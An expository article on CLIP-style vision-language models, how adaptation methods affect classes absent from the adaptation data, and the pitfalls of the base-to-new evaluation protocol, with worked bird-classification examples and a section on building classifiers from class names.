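# Vision-language models and classes absent from their adaptation data

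## How image-text models classify by name, and how the target classes can change

Vision-language models learn from pictures paired with text. The best known of those used for classification is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. One neural network, the image encoder, turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and another, the text encoder, turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. Training brings the two vectors close together when the phrase describes the picture. A user can then classify pictures by listing the class names and choosing the name whose vector is nearest to each picture's own.

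Users often have some labelled pictures as well, but rarely of every class they will encounter. For example, a bird society may have thousands of labelled photographs of garden birds but none of seabirds. It can adapt CLIP by training it further on the garden birds. *Adaptation* means any further training or adjustment of a pretrained model for a task. The garden birds are the *adapted classes* (in papers, also called "base" or "seen"), and the seabirds are the *absent classes* ("new", "novel" or "unseen"). Adaptation usually raises accuracy on the garden birds, but accuracy on the seabirds may rise, stay the same or fall sharply.

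### Learning to match pictures with captions

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, calls its training method contrastive pretraining. The training data were 400 million images with their captions, collected from the internet. At each step the model receives a batch of $B$ pairs and compares every image with every caption. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains*, a survey, give the loss in two halves. With $v_i$ for the vector of image $i$ and $u_j$ for the vector of caption $j$, the first half is

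$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot u_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(v_i\cdot u_j/\tau)}$$

This half is small when each image is more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The second half compares each caption with the images in the batch in the same way, and the full loss is the average of the two halves. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the model favours the best match, and training sets its value along with the model's weights.

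Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, point out that matching each image in a batch to its caption is a small classification problem in which the $B$ captions are the classes. According to *CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, the batches were large enough that the task was to pick the right text out of 32,768. Classifying by name is the same task with class names in place of captions.

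### From a name to a classifier

To classify a photograph of a bird, the user first puts each candidate name into a template, such as "a photo of a blue jay". The text encoder turns each phrase into a vector, and dividing that vector by its length gives a vector $w_c$ of length one for class $c$. This is the class's *text prototype*. The image encoder does the same for the photograph and produces $v$. Because both vectors have length one, their product $v\cdot w_c$ is the cosine of the angle between them, and it grows as they point in more similar directions. Dividing by $\tau$ gives the class's score, or *logit*. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

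$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(v\cdot w_c/\tau)}{\sum_{k\in\mathcal{Y}}\exp(v\cdot w_k/\tau)}$$

Here $x$ is the image and $\mathcal{Y}$ is the *label space*, the set of classes the model chooses from. Using this rule without any labelled images from the task is called *zero-shot classification*. The rule has stayed in use longer than many of the methods based on it, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) still starts from it.

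In an invented example, a photograph has cosine similarities of 0.29, 0.27 and 0.24 to the names of three birds. The multiplier $1/\tau$ is set to 100, the maximum allowed in CLIP's training. Multiplying by 100 turns the small differences between the similarities into gaps of 2 and 3 between logits, which the exponential turns into large differences in probability. The last column shows the result when the user adds a fourth name.

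| Name | Cosine similarity | Logit | Probability, three names | Probability, four names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar waxwing | 0.29 | 29 | 0.876 | 0.259 |
| Northern cardinal | 0.27 | 27 | 0.118 | 0.035 |
| Blue jay | 0.24 | 24 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Bohemian waxwing | 0.30 | 30 | – | 0.704 |

Adding the Bohemian waxwing took one pass through the text encoder. The first three logits did not change, so the cedar waxwing is still about 7.4 times as probable as the cardinal, but the model's answer changed from cedar waxwing to Bohemian waxwing. The new answer is correct if the photograph shows a Bohemian waxwing, which the model could not have identified before the name was added, but wrong if it shows a cedar waxwing, which the model had identified correctly.

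OpenAI saw the same effect when it tested harmful labels. With a label set that included terms such as "criminal" and "animal", CLIP classified about 32.3% of images of people aged 0 to 20 into an offensive category. Adding the label "child" cut the rate to about 8.7% without changing the model's weights.

A conventional classifier uses much the same arithmetic, but it starts with a random weight vector $w_c$ for each class and learns its value from images of that class, as Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*. A model built for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection, therefore has 1,000 outputs and cannot recognise a 1,001st category until someone collects labelled images, adds an output and trains it. CLIP's text encoder produces the weight vector directly from the class name, so the number of classes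 can change after training ends.

### What adaptation moves

Recognizing an absent class depends on its text prototype and on the image vectors that the model compares with it. Adaptation can change either one, with no images of the class to correct the result. Li and colleagues group methods by whether they alter prompts, encoder parameters or extracted features. This grouping is useful for navigating the literature, but methods in the same group can treat absent classes quite differently.

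*Prompch learning* is the wrong place to look for safety in small numbers.

 

Prompt learning replaces the words around a class name with trained vectors while both encoders stay frozen. In CoOp, the method that brought the idea to CLIP, the input for class $i$ is $(v_1,\dots,v_M,c_i)$, where $c_i$ represents the class name and the $M$ context vectors are the same for every class. Training may adjust only four such vectors, but every prototype depends on them. Training on robins therefore also moves the prototype for puffins, even if puffins are absent from the training data, and this often lowers accuracy on absent classes. CoCoOp, by Zhou and colleagues, adds a small network that alters the context for each image, so the prototypes differ from one photograph to the next. Another version of CoOp trains separate context vectors for each class, which leaves an absent class with no trained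 context.

*Adapters* are small trainable modules attached to a frozen model. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *CLIP-Adapter*, place two extra layers $A$ after the image encoder and blend their output with the original vector $f$:

$$f^{*}=\alpha A(f)+(1-\alpha)f$$

By default, these methods don't change the text side, so the puffin's prototype stays as it was after pretraining, but every photograph now passes through layers trained on garden birds. Tip-Adapter, another method in this family, compares a new image with stored labelled images and adds the resulting scores to those from the text. A class absent from the adaptation data has no stored images, so this comparison adds nothing to its score.

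*Low-rank updates* change the layers inside the encoders. Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024), in *Low-Rank Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, freeze each chosen weight matrix $W$ and train a correction, so that the layer computes $Wx+\gamma BAx$. The matrices $A$ and $B$ are thin (rank 2 in their experiments), and $B$ starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. They put these corrections in both encoders, so training changes both the prototypes of absent classes and the image vectors. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GLAD*, use the same kind of correction with about 1% additional parameters and test it on absent classes. Prompt learning can be slow even with few trained parameters, because every update requires backpropagation through the text encoder. On ImageNet with 16 images per class, Zanella and Ben Ayed measured a training time of two hours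 for the prompt-learning method CoOp and 50 minutes for their own method.

*Full fine-tuning* comes in two forms. The standard form, as Goyal and colleagues describe it, trains the image encoder together with one free weight vector per adapted class. The text prototypes only supply the starting values of those vectors. A user can still add the original text prototype for a puffin, but the image encoder has meanwhile shifted to suit the other classes. Goyal and colleagues propose an alternative, FLYP, which turns each label into a phrase and continues the contrastive training of both encoders, so the finished model still classifies by name. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) builds on this second form.

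| Adaptation | What training changes | Text prototype of an absent class | Image vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prompt (CoOp) | Context vectors before the name | Moves | Stay |
| Image-dependent prompt (CoCoOp) | Context vectors and a small network | Moves, differently for each image | Stay |
| Image-side adapter (CLIP-Adapter) | Layers after the image encoder | Stays | Move |
| Low-rank updates in both encoders | Thin matrices added to the weights | Moves | Move |
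| Standard full fine-tuning | Image encoder, one weight vector per adapted class | Stays, outside the trained output | Move |
| Contrastive full fine-tuning (FLYP) | Both encoders | Moves | Move |

Moving the prototypes can improve accuracy. *ORION* (2026) replaces CLIP's text encoder with a version retrained to spread the prototypes apart and leaves the image encoder unchanged. With a mid-sized CLIP model, average zero-shot accuracy over 11 datasets rose from 63.70% to 66.46%, so the original prototypes were not in the best available positions.

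### New species, new frequencies, new kinds of picture

The task may change between adaptation and use. We write $p$ for probabilities in the adaptation data, with label space $\mathcal{Y}_p$, and $q$ for probabilities in use, with label space $\mathcal{Y}_q$.

If the bird society extends its garden-bird classifier to the coast, the list of candidate species grows, so $\mathcal{Y}_q\neq\mathcal{Y}_p$. This is *label-space shift*, and the absent classes are those in $\mathcal{Y}_q$ but not in $\mathcal{Y}_p$. Lists can also shrink or overlap only in part, and *A Brief Review of Domain Adaptation* (2020) has separate names for these cases ("partial", "open set", "universal"). In the older work it reviews, a classifier should mark an image of an extra class as "unknown". A classifier built from names can instead answer "puffin" if that name is on its list. If the name is missing, the softmax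 divides all the probability among other species.

The frequencies of the classes can also change while the list stays fixed. In winter, siskins arrive in numbers but look the same as before, so $q(y)\neq p(y)$ while $q(x\mid y)=p(x\mid y)$. This is *label shift*. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate it with pneumonia, which might go from 0.1% of patients to 5% in an outbreak without any change in how it appears on an X-ray. Label shift can change the best answer for an ambiguous image. If a blurred photograph fits a greenfinch three times as well as a siskin, and the two are equally common, the probability that it shows a greenfinch is 75%. Once siskins are nine times as common, that probability falls to 25%. The zero-shot formula has no term for class frequency, so it gives the same output in both seasons.

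Lipton and colleagues correct for label shift with the ratio $q(y)/p(y)$, and they require $p(y)>0$ for every class that occurs in use. For a puffin, $p(y)$ is zero, so the ratio is undefined. Their method can therefore adjust for changes in how common each garden bird is, but it cannot add a seabird.

*Domain shift* is a change in the pictures themselves. The species and their frequencies may stay the same, but the society now wants to classify drawings from old field guides, so $q(x\mid y)\neq p(x\mid y)$. The change can also be subtler. Goyal and colleagues use iWildCam, a collection of animal photographs with 182 classes, in which the test images come from different cameras, with different backgrounds and lighting.

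It is easy to mistake one shift for another, because all three can alter the overall mix of incoming images, $q(x)$. Li and colleagues define the domain adaptation problem by a difference in $P(X)$, but a winter flock of siskins would also change $P(X)$. The shifts also occur together. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, study a new class that appears while the frequencies of the old ones change, and *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) argues that a new class is unlikely to be the only change in a real setting. A society that takes its classifier abroad will meet new species, familiar species in different numbers, and unfamiliar vegetation in the background. If overall accuracy falls there, the society cannot tell from that drop alone which of the three shifts to address.

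### Absent from adaptation, present in pretraining

The society's training photographs include no puffins, but the 400 million captions CLIP was pretrained on almost certainly mention them. CLIP's makers gathered that data with 500,000 search queries, which included every entry in WordNet, the lexical database from which ImageNet takes its categories. When researchers adapt CLIP on half of ImageNet's classes and test it on the "unseen" half, they are using names that its makers deliberately searched for. Good accuracy on the unseen half shows that adaptation preserved something the model had already learned, but it is weak evidence about accuracy on classes that were also missing from the pretraining data.

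*Reproducible Vision-Language Models Meet Concepts Out of Pre-Training* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter category, the *out-of-pretraining class*, whose name never occurred in the pretraining captions. This can be checked for OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, because its pretraining captions are public. The image encoder still grouped pictures of such classes fairly well, but the text encoder failed to place their names near the right groups. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) reports a related failure in models that join a separately trained image encoder to a language model. Even when both parts can represent zebras, the joined model fails to recognise one if the module connecting them was never trained on zebra pictures with zebra text.

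Whether a class appeared in pretraining doesn't determine whether it is an adapted class. A newly described species can be absent from pretraining and still be an adapted class if the society has labelled photographs of it. Those photographs can then teach the model a link between name and appearance that it didn't learn in pretraining. If a species is missing from both pretraining and the adaptation data, the model has never connected its name to any picture.

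## Designing a test on classes the model was not adapted to

Most published figures for absent classes come from one test, the *base-to-new protocol*, which Zhou and colleagues introduced with CoCoOp. It needs no new photographs, because the experimenter splits the classes of an existing labelled dataset in half, adapts the model on one half and measures accuracy on each half.

### The base-to-new protocol

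Zhou and colleagues chose 11 datasets. ImageNet and Caltech101 show everyday objects. Five others require finer distinctions, between breeds of pet, models of car, kinds of flower, dishes and types of aircraft. The remaining four cover scenes (SUN397), human actions (UCF101), textures (DTD) and satellite images of land (EuroSAT). The procedure is the same for each dataset:

1. Divide the classes into two equal groups, one to adapt on and one to leave out.
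2. Draw 16 labelled training images at random for each adapted class, and adapt the model on those alone.
3. Classify the test images of the adapted classes, with only the adapted classes' names on the list.
4. Classify the test images of the absent classes, with only the absent classes' names on the list.
5. Average the accuracies over several runs (Zhou and colleagues used three), and then over the datasets.

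The model is usually ViT-B/16, a mid-sized CLIP whose image encoder reads a picture in patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Papers combine the two accuracies into a harmonic mean. With $s$ for accuracy on the adapted classes and $u$ for accuracy on the absent ones,

$$H=\frac{2su}{s+u}$$

Zero-shot CLIP scores 69.34% on the first group and 74.22% on the second, so the harmonic mean is $H = 2\times 69.34\times 74.22/143.56 = 71.70$, close to the ordinary mean of 71.78. If $m$ is the ordinary mean and $d$ is the gap between the two accuracies, then $H=m-d^2/4m$, so for a given $m$ the difference between the two means grows with the square of the gap.

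| Method | Adapted classes | Absent classes | Harmonic mean | All classes on one list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.34 | 74.22 | 71.70 | 65.22 |
| CoOp | 82.69 | 63.22 | 71.66 | 65.55 |
| CoCoOp | 80.47 | 71.69 | 75.83 | 69.13 |

CoOp's ordinary mean is 72.96, more than a point above zero-shot CLIP's. But because its two accuracies differ by 19.47 points, its harmonic mean is 1.30 points lower than its ordinary mean, about the same as CLIP's harmonic mean.

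The harmonic mean of accuracy on trained and absent classes can rise even when accuracy on absent classes falls. CoCoOp scores about four points higher than zero-shot CLIP on this measure, entirely because of its gains on the classes it was trained on. Its accuracy on absent classes is 2.5 points lower than CLIP's, and it is lower on 7 of the 11 datasets.

The order of averaging also affects the score. One can average the accuracies over the datasets and then take the harmonic mean, as in the table, or take a harmonic mean for each dataset and average those. The second way never gives a higher figure, and for CoOp it gives 70.83 instead of 71.66. In *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, Marouf, Oublal and colleagues (2026) state that they use the second way for their own runs and the first for most published rows. In their main table, their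 method applied to the prompt-learning method KgCoOp scores 76.76, against 77.01 for KgCoOp alone. When they average both the same way, their method gains 0.05 instead of losing 0.25.

### The two halves differ in difficulty

Zero-shot CLIP has not been adapted to any of the classes, yet on average it scores almost five points higher on the absent half than on the half used for adaptation. It scores higher on the absent half in 9 of the 11 datasets. The classes in that half happen to be easier for it. A half is harder if it contains more classes that look alike, or more class names that CLIP learned poorly in pretraining. On StanfordCars, CLIP scores 63.37% on the adapted half and 74.89% on the absent half, while on ImageNet it scores higher on the adapted half (72.43% against 68.14%).

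To measure how much accuracy a model loses on absent classes through adaptation, a test should compare it with the unadapted model on those same classes. The gap between the adapted model's scores on adapted and absent classes is a poor measure of this loss. After CoOp training on ImageNet, accuracy is 76.47% on adapted classes and 67.88% on absent ones, a gap of more than eight points. Zero-shot CLIP scored 68.14% on the same absent classes, so adaptation lowered accuracy on them by only 0.26 points. On StanfordCars, CoOp's absent-class accuracy is 60.40%, which is 14.49 points below zero-shot CLIP.

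That comparison is slightly unfair to the adapted model. According to Zhou and colleagues, the handwritten templates in the zero-shot baseline were intensively tuned on all the classes in the test data, so the baseline had some help with the absent classes that prompt learning did not get.

*Enhancing Target-unspecific Tasks through a Features Matrix* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the division of classes as random, but it reports the same zero-shot averages as Zhou and colleagues, 69.34 and 74.22, which a new random division would almost certainly change. Anyone who draws a new division has to recompute every baseline on it. An easy way to check whether a result depends on which classes were left out is to swap the two halves and repeat the experiment.

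### What separate scoring hides

In steps 3 and 4, the list of names the model chooses from depends on whether the image's class is adapted or absent. For a photograph of a puffin, the model is given a list of seabirds, so it cannot mistake the puffin for a robin. *OpenworldAUC* (Hua, Xu and colleagues, 2025) objects that this assumes someone has already sorted the images into the two groups. *DeCoOp* (2024) had similarly argued that existing methods and settings often overlook the ability to tell the groups apart.

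Two measures make the difference explicit. Let $z_c(x)$ be the logit of class $c$ for image $x$, and take the $n$ test images that belong to absent classes:

$$\text{restricted accuracy}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\Big[y_i=\arg\max_{c\,\in\,\text{absent}} z_c(x_i)\Big]$$

$$\text{full-label-space accuracy}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\Big[y_i=\arg\max_{c\,\in\,\text{adapted}\,\cup\,\text{absent}} z_c(x_i)\Big]$$

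In an invented example, the bird society adapts its model on robins and greenfinches, then tests it on 100 photographs each of puffins and guillemots. The table shows how often the model gave each answer, first when it could choose from all four names and then when it could choose only from the two seabirds.

| True class | Robin | Greenfinch | Puffin | Guillemot | Puffin (two names) | Guillemot (two names) |
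|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puffin | 25 | 5 | 62 | 8 | 88 | 12 |
| Guillemot | 4 | 26 | 10 | 60 | 14 | 86 |

Restricted accuracy is (88 + 86)/200, or 87%. Full-label-space accuracy is (62 + 60)/200, or 61%. Of the 78 errors on the longer list, 60 are seabirds that the model classified as garden birds, an error that cannot occur under the base-to-new protocol. Full-label-space accuracy cannot exceed restricted accuracy when the logits are the same, because a correct class with the highest logit among the four names also has the highest among the two.

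The harmonic mean does not reflect these errors, however many there are. Suppose training adds 10 to the logit of every garden bird. The order within each group stays the same, for garden birds and seabirds alike, so both restricted accuracies and their harmonic mean are unchanged. On the full list, though, almost every puffin would be classified as a garden bird. Hua and colleagues prove more generally that for any classifier there is another with the same harmonic mean that performs worse when the two groups are combined.

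Zhou and colleagues did run a mixed test, with the results in the last column of the earlier table. With all names on one list, CoOp beats zero-shot CLIP by only 0.33 points, despite its labelled data. CoCoOp's advantage of 3.91 points survives. These figures cover images of both groups, and such an overall accuracy depends on the mix. If $p$ is the share of test images from adapted classes, then

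$$\text{overall accuracy}=p\,F_{\text{adapted}}+(1-p)\,F_{\text{absent}}$$

where each $F$ is full-label-space accuracy on one group. Suppose the society's model reaches 90% on garden birds and 61% on seabirds. Overall accuracy is then 87.1% if nine photographs in ten show garden birds and 63.9% if only one in ten does. Hua and colleagues found the same dependence when they varied the proportion in experiments, and they propose a measure that avoids it by comparing pairs of images. The simplest remedy is to report the two $F$ values separately.

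Restricted accuracy is still the right measure for some users. If every photograph comes from a boat trip and the society lists only seabirds, all of which are absent from the adaptation data, the model never has to choose between an absent class and one it was adapted to.

### Gains with other causes

A method may score higher on absent classes for reasons unrelated to the idea its paper proposes, commonly the choice of settings such as learning rate, training length and loss weights. In real use, there would be no absent-class images for choosing these settings, and Marouf and colleagues show that choosing without them is difficult. Their method trains two prompts and blends the resulting text prototypes with a coefficient $\alpha$: at 0 the prototypes stay near their zero-shot positions, and at 1 they specialise in the adapted classes. On Flowers102, choosing $\alpha$ by validation accuracy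 on adapted classes selected 1, and the harmonic mean was 7.19 points lower than with the best value. Treating half of the adapted classes as absent led to the same choice because the prompts had already trained on both halves, so stand-ins for absent classes are useful only if they are kept out of training altogether.

Marouf and colleagues instead chose $\alpha=0.20$ on two datasets and kept it for the rest. On eight of the others, this scored an average of only 0.18 points below the best value for each, though the reported averages still include the two datasets used for choosing. Papers that looked at absent-class results when choosing settings can often be recognized because they use different settings for each dataset, or report a "best" training length without naming the validation data. When Marouf and colleagues retuned just one loss weight in an earlier method, its harmonic mean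 rose by 0.22 points on Caltech101 and 0.26 on Flowers102, so a claimed gain of a quarter of a point could come from such tuning alone.

Extra training data can produce much larger gains. In *PromptKD*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) first adapt a large CLIP model, the teacher, on labelled images of the adapted classes. They then train a smaller student to reproduce the teacher's predictions on the entire training set, without labels, including images of the absent classes. The student also keeps the text prototypes that the teacher's text encoder computed for every class. It reaches 80.73% on the absent classes, against 76.10% for PromptSRC, the method used to train the teacher, and a harmonic mean of 83.73 against 79.97.

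The model in this experiment trains on unlabelled images of the classes treated as absent, so they are not strictly absent. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and call their method transductive, the usual term for such training. But their table compares it with methods that had neither those images nor a larger teacher, without showing how much each advantage contributed. The result is useful to someone who has unsorted seabird photographs, but is little guide to how the method would perform without them. *Guided Prompt Evolution for Vision-Language Models Adaptation* (2026) excludes such methods from its comparison for fairness, along with those that take prompt knowledge from large language models.

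Studies in this area have so far used encoders newer than CLIP's mainly as teachers. *The Professor* (Algadhi, Alzuhair and colleagues, 2026) adds a second teacher, the newer EVA-CLIP-L/14, to PromptKD. The harmonic mean rose by 0.16 points on Caltech101, 0.62 on UCF101 and 5.78 on EuroSAT. But the newer model only supplies predictions for a student to copy, so the experiment doesn't measure how much accuracy a newer encoder would lose on absent classes after adaptation. Marouf and colleagues were still using CLIP's ViT-B/16 in 2026. The size of the losses reported in this literature may not carry over to other models.

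The protocol gives every dataset equal weight in the average, although EuroSAT has five classes in each half and ImageNet has 500. A large gain on one small dataset can therefore raise the average by itself. *Modular Prompt Learning Improves Vision-Language Models* (Huang, Pedapati and colleagues, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 75.63% on absent classes, compared with 74.95% for PromptSRC. On EuroSAT, the new method scores 79.73% and PromptSRC 72.05%. Without EuroSAT, the new method averages 75.22% and PromptSRC 75.24%. The method may well suit satellite images, but these results don't support a general improvement.

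Results also vary most from run to run on EuroSAT. It has so few classes that a change in the predictions for one class can move the harmonic mean by several points. In experiments by Marouf and colleagues, CoOp's harmonic mean there was 71.18 over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 5.75. With CoOp as the starting point, their own method's largest gain over its closest competitor was 2.30 points, on EuroSAT. The two methods' standard deviations were 3.65 and 3.81, so the standard error of the difference is about three points, which is larger than the gain.

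Reporting the best seed inflates results further. For the same method, Marouf and colleagues give an average harmonic mean of 79.04 from the best of three seeds and 77.23 from the mean of all three. They label both and use the mean for their main claim, a gain of 0.78 points. Comparing one paper's best seeds with another's means could show more than twice that gain even if the methods were equally good. Huang and colleagues average six runs because of this variation. *PPOM* (2026) reduces the problem by scoring the same adapted model with and without a training-free change, so random variation in training affects both scores.

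### Baselines copied from older papers

Many papers don't run the older methods they compare against. *MMLoP* (2026) still uses the CoOp averages that Zhou and colleagues published in 2022, including 63.22% on absent classes. Other papers give different figures for nominally the same method. *Generalizable Prompt Learning of CLIP* (Cui, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) lists 67.99%, and Huang and colleagues report 60.89%. A new method that reaches 70% would beat CoOp by about 2 points or about 9, depending on which of these figures it is compared with.

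Marouf and colleagues reran CoOp on four datasets in a study of their method's components. The table compares the harmonic means, and the last two columns show how far their method exceeds each version of CoOp in that study.

| Dataset | CoOp, published 2022 | CoOp, re-run 2026 | New method's gain over published | New method's gain over re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 74.06 | 80.51 ± 1.54 | 10.27 | 3.82 |
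| StanfordCars | 68.13 | 71.98 ± 0.70 | 6.15 | 2.30 |
| EuroSAT | 68.69 | 71.18 ± 5.75 | 4.36 | 1.87 |
| Caltech101 | 93.73 | 94.42 ± 0.60 | 2.42 | 1.73 |

The re-run is higher on all four. The differences on Flowers102 and StanfordCars are several times the spread between seeds, while those on EuroSAT and Caltech101 are small enough to be noise. The new method's average gain over CoOp falls from 5.80 points to 2.43, so more than half of its apparent advantage depends on the old figures. The comparison shows that CoOp can do considerably better than the 2022 results that many papers still copy. It doesn't show that those results were wrong, because the settings may differ between the two sets of runs (the re-run used batches of 128 images, for example).

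Mixing copied and new figures can even create a false effect. In a separate table, Marouf and colleagues test CoOp with longer prompts on Flowers102. Longer prompts appear to help because the table compares the published harmonic mean for 4 context vectors, 74.06, with new results of 77.84 for 8 and 79.40 for 16. Their own run with 4 vectors scored 80.51, higher than either longer prompt.

A baseline can be weak even when it has been rerun. Marouf and colleagues also apply their method to MMA, which adapts CLIP with small added modules, and gain 0.58 points over a competing procedure in the same code. They note that both results are about seven points below the published score for MMA alone. A baseline is most convincing when the same team runs it with the same data and tuning effort as the new method, and when it at least matches the published score.

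### Checklist for a claimed gain

- Compare accuracy on absent classes with zero-shot accuracy on the same classes, whatever the harmonic mean is.
- Look for full-label-space accuracy on each group. Without it, the claim only covers users who know in advance which group an image belongs to.
- List everything the method learned from, including unlabelled images, teacher models and text from language models. Compare it with methods that had the same.
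- Find out which classes and datasets the authors used to choose the settings.
- Recompute the average without the dataset that gained most, which is often EuroSAT.
- Set the gain against the spread between seeds, and check that both sides report means.
- Check who ran the baseline, and whether a better figure for it exists elsewhere.

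## Building a classifier from class names alone

The bird society can build a seabird classifier from a list of names before it adapts the model. It has no photographs of puffins or guillemots, but it can choose what text to give the encoder for each name. On common test datasets, choosing this text well can improve accuracy by several points.

Most measurements of these choices use the CLIP models that OpenAI released in 2021 and 2022, often with text from GPT-3, a language model from 2020. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (Dong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) lists newer encoders such as EVA-CLIP and SigLIP but describes CLIP as still the most widely used. The gains below are therefore over an old model, and newer models may improve less.

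### Templates and averages

The simplest prototype for a class is the text encoder's vector for its bare name. CLIP was trained on captions, which are rarely a single word, so a bare name is unusual input. CLIP's developers reported that putting "a photo of a" before the name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points without retraining.

A template can also include the category a class name belongs to. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 to find a category covering all the classes in a dataset, such as "food" or "land use", though a person can write one in a minute. They put the category before each class name. With ViT-B/32, a CLIP model that divides images into larger patches than ViT-B/16 does, this raised average accuracy over eight datasets from 57.34% to 58.96%. More than half of the gain came from the satellite images of EuroSAT, where accuracy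 rose from 40.78% to 48.86%. Labels in that dataset, such as "Industrial", mean little without context. The category may matter less for stronger encoders. When Roth and colleagues added categories to another of their methods, the gain was 0.90 points with ViT-B/32 and 0.17 with the larger ViT-L/14.

The next option is to put the name into many templates and average the results. If $w_{c,m}$ is the vector for class $c$ in template $m$, the prototype is

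$$\bar w_c=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_{c,m},\qquad\text{and}\qquad v\cdot\bar w_c=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}v\cdot w_{c,m}$$

Averaging the vectors gives the same score as averaging the $M$ separate scores. Implementations differ in whether they rescale the average to length one. Without rescaling, the average of vectors that point in different directions has length less than one, which lowers every positive score of that class. Computing the vectors takes $M$ passes through the text encoder for each class, but only once, so classifying a photograph takes no longer than before.

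*Learning to Prompt with Text Only Supervision for Vision-Language Models* (Khattak, Naeem and colleagues, 2024) reports that CLIP's 80 handwritten templates raise the accuracy of ViT-B/16 on ImageNet from 66.72% to 68.32%. The gain is smaller and less dependable on other datasets. Roth and colleagues averaged 30 templates from the same 80 and gained 0.57 points over 11 datasets, but lost 1.80 on photographs of pets. The list includes "a tattoo of a" and "in a video game", which probably suit ImageNet's mixture of pictures better than a collection of cats and dogs.

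### Descriptions written by a language model

*What does a platypus look like?* (2022) introduces CuPL, which replaces the templates with sentences about the class. The user asks GPT-3 questions such as "Describe what a puffin looks like" and averages the vectors of several answers into the prototype. The questions are the same for every class, whereas many of CLIP's templates reflect knowledge of how a particular dataset shows its objects.

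Khattak and colleagues compared CuPL with a single template on the 11 datasets of the base-to-new protocol, using all classes of each. CuPL raised average accuracy from 65.30% to 69.31%. (They print 65.15% for the single template, but that average leaves out ImageNet.) The gain was 12.43 points on satellite images and 9.40 on textures, but only 0.66 on cars, and there was no gain on food. CuPL requires a round of queries for every class, which must be repeated whenever the list grows.

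A single template is a weak baseline, though. On ImageNet, CuPL scores 69.62%, which is 2.90 points above one template but only 1.30 above the average of 80. Averaging templates, which contain no class descriptions, therefore achieves more than half of CuPL's gain over a single template.

### Whether the content of descriptions matters

Roth and colleagues used random words to test this in DCLIP, an earlier method that adds short descriptors from GPT-3 to the class name, as in "waffle, which has a round shape". Their control, WaffleCLIP, replaces the descriptors with nonsense such as "foot loud" or "jmhj, !J#m", using 30 random texts per class. The table gives average accuracy over eight datasets with ViT-B/32.

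| What follows the class name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (one template) | 57.34 |
| Descriptors of that class (DCLIP) | 58.56 |
| Randomly drawn descriptors, the same for every class | 58.16 |
| Random words and characters (WaffleCLIP) | 58.57 |
| Descriptors of a different class | 55.03 |

Nonsense descriptors did as well as GPT-3's descriptions. The text encoder does respond to content, though, since descriptors of the wrong class (last row) scored 2.31 points below no descriptors at all. Correct descriptions should therefore have beaten nonsense. Some of GPT-3's were plainly bad, such as "webbed feet" for Peking duck, the dish, or a smell, which no photograph can show. On Stanford Cars, DCLIP scored 1.46 points below plain CLIP. Roth and colleagues suspect that different BMW models received the same generic BMW descriptors, which drew their prototypes together.

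*LLMs as Visual Explainers* (2023) also credits averaging, which it argues reduces the noise in a class name's vector. But the variation has to come from the text. When Roth and colleagues added random noise directly to the finished vectors, accuracy stayed the same or fell.

Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024) responded in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* with a test that removes the averaging over names. Each class gets one text with its name, such as "An image of apple pie", and other texts that describe it without the name, such as "crispy brown crust". The name has its own weight in the score, and they report accuracy at the best weight. DCLIP's descriptors added at most 0.35 points to plain CLIP's accuracy on five of seven datasets, 0.90 on scenes and 2.39 on satellite images. With the name's weight at zero, descriptions from Llama 3, a newer language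 model, gave 3.47% accuracy on photographs of 200 bird species, compared with 0.5% for guessing.

Ma and colleagues raised accuracy on the birds from 51.69% to 53.80% by selecting, for each class, the five descriptors that best separated it from its look-alikes. But their method compares each descriptor with labelled images of every class, so it cannot select descriptors for a puffin without photographs.

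DCLIP's short descriptors therefore seem to work almost entirely through averaging. CuPL's full sentences help somewhat beyond that. In the ImageNet comparison by Khattak and colleagues, random words score 68.34%, level with the 80 templates and 1.28 points below CuPL. CuPL and the random-word method differ in the number and length of their texts, but number is unlikely to explain the gap, since Roth and colleagues saw little change when they doubled the number of random texts.

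### Subclass names

Sometimes the trouble is that the class name is too broad. CIFAR20, a collection of small images, has a class called "large man-made outdoor things", which covers bridges, castles, roads and skyscrapers. Novack, McAuley and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLS*, deal with such classes in four steps:

1. Ask GPT-3 for ten types of each class, and add the class itself to the list.
2. Compute probabilities over all the subclasses of all classes together.
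3. Multiply each subclass's probability by the one that the ordinary classifier gives to its parent class.
4. Find the subclass with the highest product, and answer with its parent.

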